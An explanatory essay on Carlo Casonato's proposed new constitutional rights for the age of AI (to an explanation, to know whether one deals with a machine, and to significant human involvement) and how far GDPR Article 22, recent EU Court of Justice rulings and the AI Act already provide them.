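# Carlo Casonato's proposed new rights for the age of artificial intelligence

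## Why does Casonato think AI calls for new constitutional rights?

Carlo Casonato is an Italian constitutional lawyer who has argued since 2019 that people need new rights in response to artificial intelligence. He proposed three: to have a machine's decision explained, to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and to have a human play a significant part in a decision. According to the University of Trento, he is professor of comparative constitutional law there, holds a Jean Monnet Chair (a teaching post with EU backing) in AI and EU law, and founded and edits the *BioLaw Journal*. He has also sat on Italy's National Bioethics Committee, and he treats AI much as bioethicists treat a new medical technique, which the law should not necessarily allow just because it is possible.

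The argument took shape in 2019. *Potenzialità e sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), a short commentary on a set of conference papers, contains an early version of the right to a human decision. *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale* (2019), a longer survey published that May, identifies the "decision paradigm" as the main issue of AI in its abstract. Casonato condensed and updated that survey in *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale* (2019), which presents the three rights together. He published an article on the courts in 2020. The English chapter *AI and Constitutionalism* (2021) lists new "human" rights, meaning rights that people hold as humans, to keep AI centred on people. *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo* (2022), in the journal *DPCE Online*, pairs new rights with new powers that the law must limit. The English paper *Unlocking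 the Synergy* (2023) reorders and expands the list.

### What a constitutional right adds

Parliament can pass or repeal an ordinary statute by simple majority, but constitutional rights bind Parliament itself. In Italy, the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that violates one, and a constitutional amendment takes two votes in each chamber, at least three months apart, with an absolute majority in the second vote. Judges also interpret ordinary statutes in light of constitutional rights, so a constitutional right can affect laws on credit or hiring that don't mention it.

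Casonato wants the new rights to have constitutional rank because he sees AI as a question of power. Constitutionalism, the tradition of limiting power by law to protect rights, was applied first to kings and later to judges and parliaments. In the 2019 commentary, Casonato argues that it must now extend to the handful of companies that hold enormous quantities of personal data and have the AI to exploit them. He compares these companies to Hobbes's Leviathan, the absolute ruler whose subjects create him by giving up their own power, because users voluntarily hand over their data in exchange for apps. National law has trouble reaching this kind of power because the power has no clear location. By 2023, Casonato was calling AI a technology "in a league of its own" because it acts with some autonomy, its makers cannot fully predict or inspect it, and people rebuild their cities and homes to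 suit it.

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict a person's traits or behaviour. A company can combine a person's searches, card payments and movements, then use software to infer things the person may never have disclosed, such as their state of health, sexual orientation or propensity to commit crimes. Casonato adds that a profile captures a "historical self", the sum of a person's past choices, so profiling tends to offer people more of what they have chosen before.

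A system is a black box when people can see its output but nobody, including its makers, can follow how it got there. A machine-learning system adjusts a vast number of internal values (175 billion for ChatGPT, according to Casonato) until its outputs fit its training examples. No programmer writes the rule for each decision, and a single value seldom corresponds to a reason a person would recognize. Casonato concludes that a doctor or judge who cannot explain a decision loses the authority to make it, and that when the system makes a mistake, it is hard and sometimes impossible to find where it went wrong.

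### The articles already in force

The Italian Constitution dates from 1946 and 1947, before Alan Turing proposed his test of whether a machine can pass for a person, but Casonato thinks its principles adapt well to AI. He uses the phrase "constitutionally oriented AI" for AI that is regulated and used according to principles already in the constitution, and he goes through the text article by article to show how much it already covers.

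Under Article 1 of the Italian Constitution, sovereignty belongs to the people. Casonato thinks political profiling endangers this. Platforms show voters news, some of it false, chosen to match their presumed tastes, and voters take the selection for the whole picture. If a few firms can sway enough votes this way, the people remain sovereign only formally, while others exercise that sovereignty in practice. His example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns. In June 2019 the Italian data protection authority fined Facebook one million euros over the affair. Fifty-seven Italians had downloaded an app through their Facebook accounts, and the app had collected the data of 214,077 others who had neither installed it nor agreed to the collection. The fine is not evidence that anyone's vote changed, and Casonato himself writes only of a "probable"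 influence on the US presidential election and on Brexit.

Casonato discusses equality (Article 3) through medicine and the courts, where the evidence is mixed. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues re-examined more than 758,000 bail decisions from New York and estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by almost 25 per cent while jailing as many people, or cut jailing by over 40 per cent with no rise in crime. (Casonato confuses the two figures in his main text but reports them correctly in a footnote.) The algorithm would also have narrowed racial disparities. Casonato contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which he presents as a case where skin colour influenced the assessment of risk.

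Casonato's strongest argument rests on Article 111 of the Italian Constitution and requires no new right. Judges must state reasons for their decisions, and a black box cannot supply them, so he concludes that fully automated courts would be unconstitutional in substance. He acknowledges that a well-built machine judge would do well on impartiality, on the guarantee of a judge fixed in advance by law (Article 25) and on the reasonable length of trials. Medicine falls under the right to health in Article 32, which imposes no duty to give reasons. His argument there relies partly on a 2017 Italian statute that describes the relationship between doctor and patient as one of care and trust, which he finds hard to reconcile with the even detachment of a robot doctor.

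On work (Articles 1 and 4), Casonato cites forecasts, largely from the McKinsey Global Institute, that repetitive jobs requiring few digital skills would fall from 40 to 30 per cent of demand within ten years, while highly technical jobs would gain the difference. Earlier waves of technology caused similar shifts, but he thinks the speed of this one will make it practically impossible for the same workers to retrain, and he wants the state to change schooling and training early. Article 41 allows the law to restrain private business for the sake of safety, liberty and human dignity. Casonato would use it where consent has failed. The consent requirement was meant to protect people's privacy, but they accept apps' terms without reading them, so consent has become the usual way they give their privacy away.

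A court can apply Article 111 directly, but Articles 1 and 4 mostly set a direction for policy, and neither gives someone refused a loan by an algorithm a claim against the bank. Casonato's new rights are meant to fill this gap between general principles and individual claims, though critics dispute how large the gap is.

### Assistance, not replacement

Casonato bases the new rights on the claim that AI may assist human decisions but should never wholly replace them. In arguing this, he disagrees with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics.

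Kahneman held that moods, loyalties and private interests distort human judgement, and that AI would choose better for people "because it will be noise free". The 2020 article *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia* applies this view to the courts. A judge may be too tired or distracted to study the file, may decide the case for reasons that have little to do with it, and may find a respectable justification afterwards. A machine could work around the clock without these failings. Casonato took Kahneman's view from reports of talks, and his paraphrase, that no human choice is ever really rational, is stronger than the line he quotes. Kahneman uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation, as when two judges give different sentences for the same offence, which is a narrower complaint than the paraphrase suggests and harder to dismiss.

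In his main 2019 article, Casonato begins his reply with three technical reasons. Machines excel at single tasks ("weak AI") but fall far short of the whole range of human abilities ("strong AI"), and even at a single task such as recognising faces they make mistakes that any person would spot. They also inherit human bias, because people choose the algorithms and the examples the system learns from. And they are opaque, so nobody can check whether the steps behind a decision were sound. Of the three, the point about bias is the best answer to Kahneman, because a system free of noise can still be biased, and it will then err in the same direction every time.

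Casonato concedes that progress may remove all three obstacles: strong AI may arrive, AI may take over its own programming, and researchers may learn to make machine learning intelligible. He doesn't think this would settle the matter, because "philosophical-anthropological" questions would remain. In his view, some human qualities have no artificial substitute. He lists imagination, creativity, consciousness, empathy, emotion, the benefit of the doubt and the curiosity that goes with it, the knowledge that one does not know, and the search for meaning.

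Casonato therefore concludes that people and machines should each do the work that suits them best. In his 2019 commentary he defines the limit more precisely, and would forbid machines from fully replacing people when a decision both matters to the person concerned and requires discretion. A system could run traffic lights, but it should not award driving licences on its own, much less decide who enters intensive care, when life support ends, who may own a gun or whether a defendant is guilty.

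### The argument in late 2026

The claim that AI has only narrow abilities has weakened the most of Casonato's technical reasons. A single general-purpose model now converses, writes software, does original mathematics and finishes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. How much this weakens his argument depends on which of his definitions of strong AI is used. In 2019 he defined it as a system that could do anything a human can, as well or better, and current models have come a long way towards that. His 2020 article adds that the system must do so with awareness, which performance alone cannot establish.

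Casonato's own later writing reflects advances in AI. In 2023 he described ChatGPT as giving the impression of an interlocutor perhaps more intelligent and intuitive than ourselves, though prone to making things up, and he proposed a right to benefit from AI where it outperforms people, provided a human stays involved. In *L'AI Act e la trasparenza, tra tracciabilità, spiegabilità e conoscibilità*, a chapter written after the EU adopted its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, Casonato, Fasan and Tomasi observe that more and more systems pass the Turing test. His conclusion about human decisions has not changed. He told FBK Magazine in December 2024 that a person must always be responsible for what high-risk systems decide, and he leads a project on medicine that aims at "meaningful human control" (BioDiritto, 2024). In his introduction to the forum *AI Act* (2025), he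 still wants constitutional principles to guide a technology of extraordinary potential.

The other two technical reasons have held up better. Models now write much of the code for new models, as Casonato foresaw they might, but they still learn largely from human records, and he explains in a 2023 paper why cleaning those records is not enough. His example is a system that treated race as a sign of dangerousness because of an accurate statistic, the higher share of African Americans in US prisons. Models also remain opaque. They can write a plausible rationale for almost anything, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer, and Casonato and colleagues still count the black box among the main obstacles to explaining decisions. But he has already said that these technical reasons might stop applying, so a permanent rule against replacement has to be justified by the philosophical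 ones.

The human qualities Casonato cites in 2019 probably can't support his argument as he states it. He mostly reports other people's claims about them rather than arguing for them himself. He takes imagination from the physicist Peter Higgs, consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and empathy from the physicist Roberto Cingolani. Each claim is a prediction that machines will never have some quality, and it can fail just as technical predictions can. The claim about imagination looks the weakest, since anyone competent can judge a proof without knowing who or what produced it. The claim about consciousness is stronger, because on Tononi's integrated information theory consciousness depends on a system's physical organisation, so clever behaviour is no evidence of it. But the theory is heavily disputed, and even if it is right, it doesn't explain why whoever decides on a gun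 licence must be conscious.

Another problem with empathy is that it may be part of what Kahneman meant by noise. A judge who feels for one defendant and not for the next will treat like cases differently. Casonato knows that some people class the emotional side of judgement as noise. He answers that the objectivity of algorithms is only presumed, which is again a technical reason.

Elsewhere, Casonato makes two better arguments, which would hold even if machines were wiser and kinder than any judge. One is that somebody must answer for a decision; under Article 28 of the Constitution, Italian officials are directly liable for acts that violate rights. The other is that a society that hands a class of decisions to machines gives up making them itself, which is a political choice. These arguments support a somewhat narrower conclusion than his, because a person can answer for a decision without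 having shaped it, and Casonato wants the human part to be significant.

### The legal status he claims

In his main article of 2019, Casonato speaks of "new (or renewed)" legal positions, which he builds by interpretation rather than by drafting an amendment. The right to an explanation would extend the courts' duty to give reasons, set out in Article 111, to any public or private decision that affects a person's legal position. He draws on the old idea of judgement by one's peers to support the right to a human decision. The right to know whether one is dealing with a machine is the only one he says could have "substantially constitutional" standing, meaning the weight of a constitutional right without a place in the text. Italian law has a precedent in privacy, which courts protect as a constitutional right although no article names it. But privacy gained that status because judges accepted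 the interpretation, and Casonato's proposal will not bind courts until judges accept it too.

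## What would each right give a person?

Casonato sets out the three rights in about two pages near the end of his main 2019 article. He names neither a defendant nor a remedy for any of them, so readers must infer from his reasons who would owe what to whom.

### An explanation in ordinary language

Under Casonato's proposal, the person a decision concerns could demand an explanation, in terms they can follow, of the logic behind the machine's output. He does not mean a technical description, which few people could use. Someone refused a mortgage might learn that the system counted two short employment contracts against her and gave little weight to her savings.

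Casonato models this right on the judge's duty to give reasons under Article 111. Article 3 of Law 241 of 1990 already requires public bodies to give reasons for administrative acts, such as refusing a licence, and Casonato would extend the duty to private decisions that affect someone's legal position. The natural defendant is the court, public office, bank or employer that takes the decision. The software's maker would owe the person nothing directly, though a bank that must explain its refusals will presumably press its supplier for the information it needs.

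Extending the right to private decisions is a large step, because private parties mostly don't have to give reasons. A landlord, for example, may choose between two applicants without explaining why, as long as he doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Read literally, Casonato's wording would cover the landlord too. The context suggests that he means only decisions in which a machine played a part, but then a customer rejected by a program would have a right to reasons that a customer rejected by a clerk would not. Casonato doesn't discuss this difference, though one could defend it on the ground that a single program may decide for every customer in the country.

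Some people consider the demand technically impossible to meet. Casonato answers that a decision whose reasons nobody can understand has essentially no legitimacy, and that a right this important shouldn't give way because it is hard to honour. He also points to research on making machine learning transparent or replacing it with methods that are easier to follow, including a 2019 paper in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. His answer works best if the right limits which systems a decider may use, because the law can require a bank to use a method it can explain, even though it can't make the bank explain an inexplicable one. On that reading, the right amounts to a ban on black boxes wherever someone's legal position is at stake. The drawback is any loss of accuracy when the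 bank switches methods, which Casonato doesn't estimate.

Andrea Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Florence, argues in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* (2019) that a right to know the logic of a decision presupposes that the decision has a logic, meaning a chain of steps that someone can retrace and check. A machine-learning system may offer no such chain, since its makers build it to estimate how likely an event is, not to explain why it will happen. Learning that an algorithm decided your case doesn't help much if nobody can say how it combined the facts.

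Simoncini also explains better than Casonato why this should trouble lawyers. According to one school of legal theory, a rule or ruling binds people because it gives them a reason to act. If nobody can understand the reason, it is hard to say why anyone should obey. The argument works for courts and public offices, but it has less force against a bank, which can refuse a loan without claiming that anyone must obey it.

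### Knowing whether the other party is human

Anyone who talks to a system that could pass for a person would have a right to know that it is a machine. This right applies more widely than the right to an explanation, because it covers conversations that involve no decision. It also requires much less disclosure, since the person needs only this one fact before she relies on the answers. The duty to disclose it would presumably fall on whoever offers the system to the public.

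Casonato gives several reasons why people should know when they are dealing with a machine. They are entitled to understand the possible consequences of what they do in daily life, and a machine can instantly pass everything they tell it into a global network, where they may never regain control of it. They may feel cheated if they entrust their health, secrets or affections to a humanlike robot that they took for a person. They may also rely on it wrongly or expect empathy that it doesn't have. Finally, he thinks that not knowing could affect their dignity, at least in some activities. He quotes a 2017 report by UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology: "Dignity is inherent to human beings, not to machines or robots."

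The point about data is the weakest of these. A human call-centre worker also types what callers say into a database, and a program can run on a computer that doesn't send data anywhere. Someone worried about her data needs to know where it goes, and she can't reliably tell that from whether the listener is human. The UNESCO sentence also falls somewhat short, because it explains why a robot lacks dignity but not how mistaking a robot for a human injures a person's dignity. Misplaced trust and the expectation of empathy make a stronger case. People say things to a doctor or a friend because they assume someone understands and cares, and the disclosure would correct that assumption before they act on it.

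Simoncini (2026), in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*, describes an experiment on how persuasive such conversations can be. Some 900 people spent five minutes discussing a contentious topic online with either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4, without knowing which, and then recorded whether they had changed their minds. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the humans when it had no information about the participant, and much more persuasive when the researchers gave it a few basic details, namely age, gender, education and occupation. Because none of the participants knew whether they were talking to a machine, the experiment doesn't show whether a notice would have protected them. The results suggest that a machine's access to personal details matters at least as much as whether people know they are talking to a machine.

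The idea predates 2019. Casonato cites a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. By his account, the group asked whether people have a right to know if they are dealing with a human being or an AI artefact. He answers yes, and adds the claim about constitutional standing.

### A significant human part

The third right Casonato proposed in 2019 would entitle people to decisions made through a process with a "significant" human component. It would apply to public and private decision-makers whenever a decision is important enough, and affects people concretely enough, that someone should examine the reasoning behind it. Casonato never defines "significant", and his four grounds for the right would require the human to do quite different things.

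One of Casonato's proposed rights is to receive decisions that in some way come from one's peers, as under the old right to a jury. He doubts that even the most humanlike machine could count as a peer. For Italy the jury is only an analogy, because most Italian judges are career officials, and ordinary citizens join them only in trials for the most serious crimes. Still, if the point is to be judged by a peer, a human has to make the decision, not just approve a machine's verdict.

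Casonato says that error and bias mark these systems "at least for now". Somebody has to be able to spot them, and that may not be the official in charge of the case. Bias appears as a pattern across many decisions, so a person who sees one file at a time can easily miss it. A statistician who audits a year's decisions has a better chance, although she may never handle an individual case.

Casonato asks for human supervision of the process because it is opaque. But a supervisor can't see how the machine reached its output any better than the person affected can. Her only check is to form her own view of the case and compare the output with it.

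Responsibility is the least demanding of these rights. It requires that someone hold the office and answer for how it is used. In the abstract of his 2019 commentary, Casonato calls for "precise and direct human responsibility". A named official with the power to overrule the machine would satisfy this, even if she always agreed with it.

So the human's part in a decision could range from making a full judgement to merely signing it, and the value of the right depends on how large that part is. If anything, Casonato has moved towards asking for less human involvement. In 2023 he writes of decisions "subject to significant human oversight", which describes a person who watches and corrects the process, while his 2019 wording suggests a person who contributes to it.

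Casonato cites a similar principle from Simoncini, who calls it non-exclusivity. It requires the process to include a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated decision. Simoncini derives it partly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and partly from an American case, *Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consult COMPAS so long as the decision did not rest on the program alone. His version is more exact than Casonato's because it specifies what the human must be able to do.

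He doubts that it works, though. Simoncini argues that once an organisation brings an automated system into a human decision, the system tends over time to determine the decision, more because it is convenient than because it is accurate. It saves officials the work of studying the case and writing reasons, and it makes their choice look scientific. Departing from its output takes effort and is risky, as when a doctor goes against diagnostic software. The person harmed by the decision can hardly prove this, because the official can always say that she considered the output and happened to agree. Simoncini's 2026 article gives the example of a bank director who needs permission from above to depart from a customer's credit score.

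Simoncini therefore proposes that the principle should count as met only if the human can give her own reasons for following the algorithm, or can at least explain something about its logic. Reasons of her own seem to be the best available meaning of "significant". They fit all of Casonato's four grounds except the bias that shows up across many cases, and a court can check whether they are coherent. However, the test has become easier to cheat since 2019, because the software that recommends a refusal can now also write plausible reasons for the official to sign.

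Human oversight may also take a form other than an individual right. Fasan (2022), in *I principi costituzionali nella disciplina dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, considers whether it is emerging as a constitutional principle. A principle can guide lawmakers and judges even when nobody sues, which would help with bias that no single claimant can see.

### A diagnosis by chat

Suppose a patient photographs a mole and sends the picture to her clinic's chat service. A program classifies the mole as harmless. A chatbot then tells her, writing warmly and in the first person, that she doesn't need to come in. That evening, a dermatologist approves the message in a batch of two hundred.

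Under Casonato's right to know whether an interlocutor is human or artificial, the clinic would have to tell her that a program is writing to her, ideally before she sends the picture. She could then telephone instead, and she wouldn't mistake the chatbot's warm tone for a doctor's concern. But a dermatologist approved the message, so both a human and a program were involved. A useful notice would say what each of them did.

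She could also ask why the program classified the mole as harmless. A list of numerical weights would not help her. A good answer would be that the mole's outline and colour resembled those of harmless moles in the training images, and that the program did not consider her family history. A chatbot can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the clinic would have to be able to vouch for its accuracy. The 2019 right may not apply to her at all, since it covers decisions that affect a person's legal position and a diagnosis is an opinion about her skin. The refusal of an appointment comes closer to such a decision. In his 2023 paper, Casonato treats diagnosis as an obvious case. His main example of the black box problem is a doctor who presents a diagnosis without being able to explain it, and he does not mention legal position there.

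The dermatologist provides the human involvement. Even if she spent only four seconds on the picture, the clinic could name someone who answers for the advice, which is enough to meet the ground of responsibility. But she would fail Simoncini's test unless she could say why she agreed. If she opened the patient's file, noticed a family history of melanoma and called the patient in, her involvement would be "significant" on any reading. Of the rights, this one probably matters most to the patient. The notice and the explanation might prompt her to seek a second opinion, but they don't oblige anyone to examine the mole.

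### The list of 2023

In 2023 Casonato divided his proposals into old rights that need adapting and new ones. He put the right to know who or what one is talking to and the right to an explanation in the old group. He treated both as updated forms of informed consent, the rule that a doctor needs the agreement of a patient who understands what she is agreeing to. He kept the right to human involvement among the new rights and called it "human in the loop". It means that a person always supervises a decision made with AI, can correct it and takes responsibility for it.

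The change of label makes the two rights in the old group look less new than they did in 2019, although even then Casonato called his proposals "new (or renewed)". Their content is still new, since no constitutional text mentions a right to know that one is talking to a machine. It helps his case that they rest on established law. Italy's Constitutional Court held in 2008 that informed consent to medical treatment is a right of the person, based on Articles 2, 13 and 32 of the Constitution. At least in medicine, a judge who accepts that ruling only has to apply it to a new situation.

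Consent is a much better basis for the right to know that one is dealing with a machine than for the right to an explanation. A patient who learns that a chatbot is answering her can stop typing, but an applicant whose loan the bank has already refused has nothing to consent to. She wants to know what went wrong and whether she can contest it, so the duty to give reasons, Casonato's own basis in 2019, suits the right to an explanation better. His reliance on consent is also a little odd, given his earlier complaint that people consent to apps' terms without reading them. People might read a one-line notice that a machine is speaking, but they probably wouldn't read a page of explanation attached to every automated decision.

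Casonato seems to sort the rights by whether they derive from older ones. He doesn't sort them by whether the law already protects them, because he calls the right to a human in the loop new while saying that the GDPR partly recognises it. Until recently nobody needed a right to a human decision-maker, because all decision-makers were human. In 2019 he traced this right too to an older source, the jury of peers, but his 2023 defence of it omits that argument. It starts instead from discrimination, arguing that accurate data can still produce discriminatory results, so a person must check them. He keeps opacity, error and responsibility as grounds.

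The next new right is a right to discontinuity, or inconsistency. It targets what Casonato calls "conservative profiling", which keeps offering people what they chose before. He worries most about politics, where he fears that people, especially young people, will grow more extreme because they don't encounter real disagreement. The right would let them "step out of the bubble" and leave their past selves behind. He doesn't say what a platform would have to do. It could offer a switch that turns profiling off, which would be easy to require, but many people would never use it. He also wants people to be stimulated to engage with what is different, which suggests a duty to show them things they didn't ask for. Whoever chose those things would gain some of the influence over opinion that worries Casonato.

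A right to a human environment would limit how far cities and homes are rebuilt to suit AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls such surroundings an "envelope", and Casonato compares their spread to the touch of King Midas, who turned everything to gold and starved. Casonato would confine the envelope to places where people want AI's performance to come first, and give them a right to surroundings made for humans everywhere else. As an individual right, this is the vaguest on the list. A resident who no longer recognises her city has a grievance, but it is hard to say whom she should sue or what a court should order. Decisions about streets and cameras also usually belong to elected councils.

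The last is a right to AI. Casonato observes that his other rights are all in some way "against" AI, but that AI can help professionals work faster and more accurately in medical diagnosis, traffic control, farming and climate research. Where the benefits are high and the risks low, he would let people claim the benefits. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. He reverses this into "the right to be subject to a decision based on automated processing", provided that a human is also involved. He connects this right to Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

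A decision made by a person using AI can satisfy both Article 22, which lets someone object to a decision made without a human, and Casonato's inversion of it, which lets her object to one made without AI. The earlier rights mostly restrain or correct people who have already chosen to use AI, but this one would oblige a hospital to obtain it, and someone would have to pay for that. If the software recognises dangerous moles better than dermatologists do alone, the patient could insist that her clinic use it.

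## How much of this does Article 22 of the GDPR, and the law since, already grant?

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest existing law to the right to a human part in decisions. Casonato traces it to a similar article in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, so the idea is much older than his proposal. Article 22 binds companies and public offices. It does not bind the police or criminal courts when they deal with crime, and a separate directive covers that work.

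### The terms of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. Judges use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital doesn't create a duty on its own.

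Under Article 22(2), an organisation may still leave the decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has given explicit consent.

Even then, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards under Article 22(3). At the least, the person must be able to state her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain safeguards, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that these must include the same three. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data, which an automated decision can use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The clinic that assessed a patient's mole by chat therefore couldn't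 rely on a contract alone to let a program turn her away.

### The consent objection

Casonato sees Article 22 as a sign that EU law is moving towards the right he proposes, but he thinks its exceptions endanger that right. He objects most to the exception for consent. People click through terms they haven't read, which he calls "knowingly disinformed" consent, so companies can easily get the agreement that lifts the ban. He thinks this leaves most of the right without substance. In a footnote, he describes the whole GDPR, which still treats informed consent as the cornerstone of data protection, as a blunt weapon against AI. His 2023 paper doesn't return to the consent exception.

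In 2019 Casonato quoted the contract and consent exceptions but didn't mention the safeguards in Article 22(3), which apply only to those two exceptions. This makes his conclusion too strong, because someone who consents to an automated decision gives up human involvement beforehand but can still obtain human intervention afterwards.

He also doesn't discuss the GDPR's conditions for valid consent. Under Article 7, an organisation that asks for consent in a document covering other matters must make the request clearly distinguishable and use plain language. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and a court deciding whether it was freely given must look closely at whether the company made its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service didn't need. A consent clause buried in an app's terms should fail these conditions, so Casonato's complaint is partly about poor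 enforcement of existing law. But withdrawing consent does little for someone who has already been refused, because it doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful.

Much of the objection still holds, because the safeguards work only if the person asks for them, and someone who didn't read the terms may not know that she can. A refusal at least gives her a reason to find out. The consent exception weakens the right considerably, but it is an exaggeration to call the right "emptied".

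Casonato probably should have paid more attention to the contract exception. It allows an automated decision that is "necessary" for the contract, even if the person hasn't agreed to automation, so the strength of the protection depends on how strictly courts interpret "necessary".

### A loan refused online

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 5,000 euros on a bank's website. A program compares her details with those of past borrowers and refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application.

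If she hasn't consented, the refusal falls under Article 22(1), and the bank needs another exception. If no statute authorises the practice, the bank will argue that automated decisions are necessary for lending online. European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank whose staff could review the applications may well lose, which would make the refusal unlawful. She could complain to the data protection authority or go to court, but neither route entitles her to the loan. At most, she can probably expect a new decision with a person involved, and compensation if she can prove damage.

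Now suppose she ticked a separate box agreeing to an automated decision. If the consent is valid, the bank may refuse her application automatically. It must have told her beforehand that it uses automated decisions and given her meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. After the refusal, she can ask for an employee to look at the case and can explain, for example, that her two short employment contracts covered colleagues on parental leave. If she doesn't ask, no human considers her application. She can also request an explanation, which the bank must normally provide free within a month.

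Casonato's right would require a person to play a significant part in the decision before anyone was refused, even someone who had consented to an automated decision. It would also cover a case that Article 22 may miss, in which an employee glances at the program's recommendation and approves it. That decision is arguably not "solely" automated, so neither the article's ban nor its safeguards would apply.

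Article 22 is better in other respects. It includes a right to contest the decision, which Casonato's list lacks. It also identifies who must comply, namely the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Authorities can fine a controller that violates the article.

### When a credit score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the gap left by the word "solely". A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers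 made the decisions.

The Court rejected that division of labour. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that had referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how the score was calculated.

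The judges also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Casonato's complaint about inattentive users is weaker here, because the ban protects even applicants who have never heard of it, unless an exception applies.

Under SCHUFA, Article 22 may still cover the woman seeking 5,000 euros even if a bank employee signs the decision. She would have to show that the bank relies heavily on the score, which could be difficult without access to its other decisions. If the employee really weighs the score against her savings and her history as a customer, the ruling probably doesn't help her. The remedy is also limited, because the human intervention she can demand over the score comes from the credit agency, whose staff can correct the score but can't grant the loan.

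### The right to an explanation

For several years scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions an explanation "of the decision reached", but Article 22 does not. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation therefore gave people only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by Articles 13 to 15 had to be useful to the person and amounted to a right to an explanation.

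The Court of Justice settled the main point in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which BAILII, a free case-law database, reproduces in full. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found that the agency owed her more information, but the enforcement authority declined to act, even though the agency had given her nothing further.

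The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a full list of computational steps isn't enough, because she couldn't follow it. The company must give an explanation she can understand however complex the system is. This is very close to what Casonato asked for in 2019, when he ruled out technical explanations and refused to accept technical difficulty as a reason to deny the right.

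The Court suggested that such an explanation could be enough if it told the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank might write that it would have approved the loan had she been in her current job a year longer. This is useful to the applicant, and a company can often work it out by rerunning the program with altered data, without understanding how the program reaches its result. It may not satisfy Casonato, who wants the reasoning itself to be open to examination, because knowing which change would have reversed the refusal doesn't tell the applicant whether the bank had a good reason to consider that factor.

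The Court required trade secrets to be balanced against the right of access case by case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court found Austria's rule that secrets normally defeat the right of access incompatible with the GDPR. The judgment covers only automated decisions within Article 22, so an applicant refused by an employee who gave moderate weight to a score needs another legal basis for an explanation.

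### The AI Act's three articles

The AI Act supplies some of what the GDPR lacks. Casonato cited it in 2023, while it was still a draft, and some of his article numbers have since changed. The duty to disclose that a system is artificial, then Article 52, is now Article 50, and the right to an explanation, then Article 68c, is now Article 86. Human oversight is still in Article 14. He also treated draft Article 13, on transparency, as a new form of informed consent, but the "users" it protects are the organisations that operate a system, such as the bank in a loan case.

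Article 50 of the AI Act comes closest to granting one of Casonato's rights outright. Since 2 August 2026, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them, by the start of the interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty isn't limited to high-risk uses, but it doesn't apply where a reasonably attentive person would find it obvious that the system is AI, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Parliament's 2023 draft would also have required the notice to state, where relevant, which functions used AI and whether a human oversaw them. The final text omits this, so the clinic's patient would learn that a chatbot was writing to her but not that a dermatologist had approved its message.

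Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right goes further than the GDPR by including decisions that a human made based on the system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, but only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It generally doesn't cover diagnostic software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, since the Act regulates those products through a different annex. Article 86 may therefore give a patient no right to an explanation of why a program classified her mole as harmless.

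Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this role to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions are more concrete than Casonato's word "significant", but they impose duties on companies without giving a loan applicant the right to have a human consider her case. She can complain to the supervising authority if she thinks a company has broken the Act.

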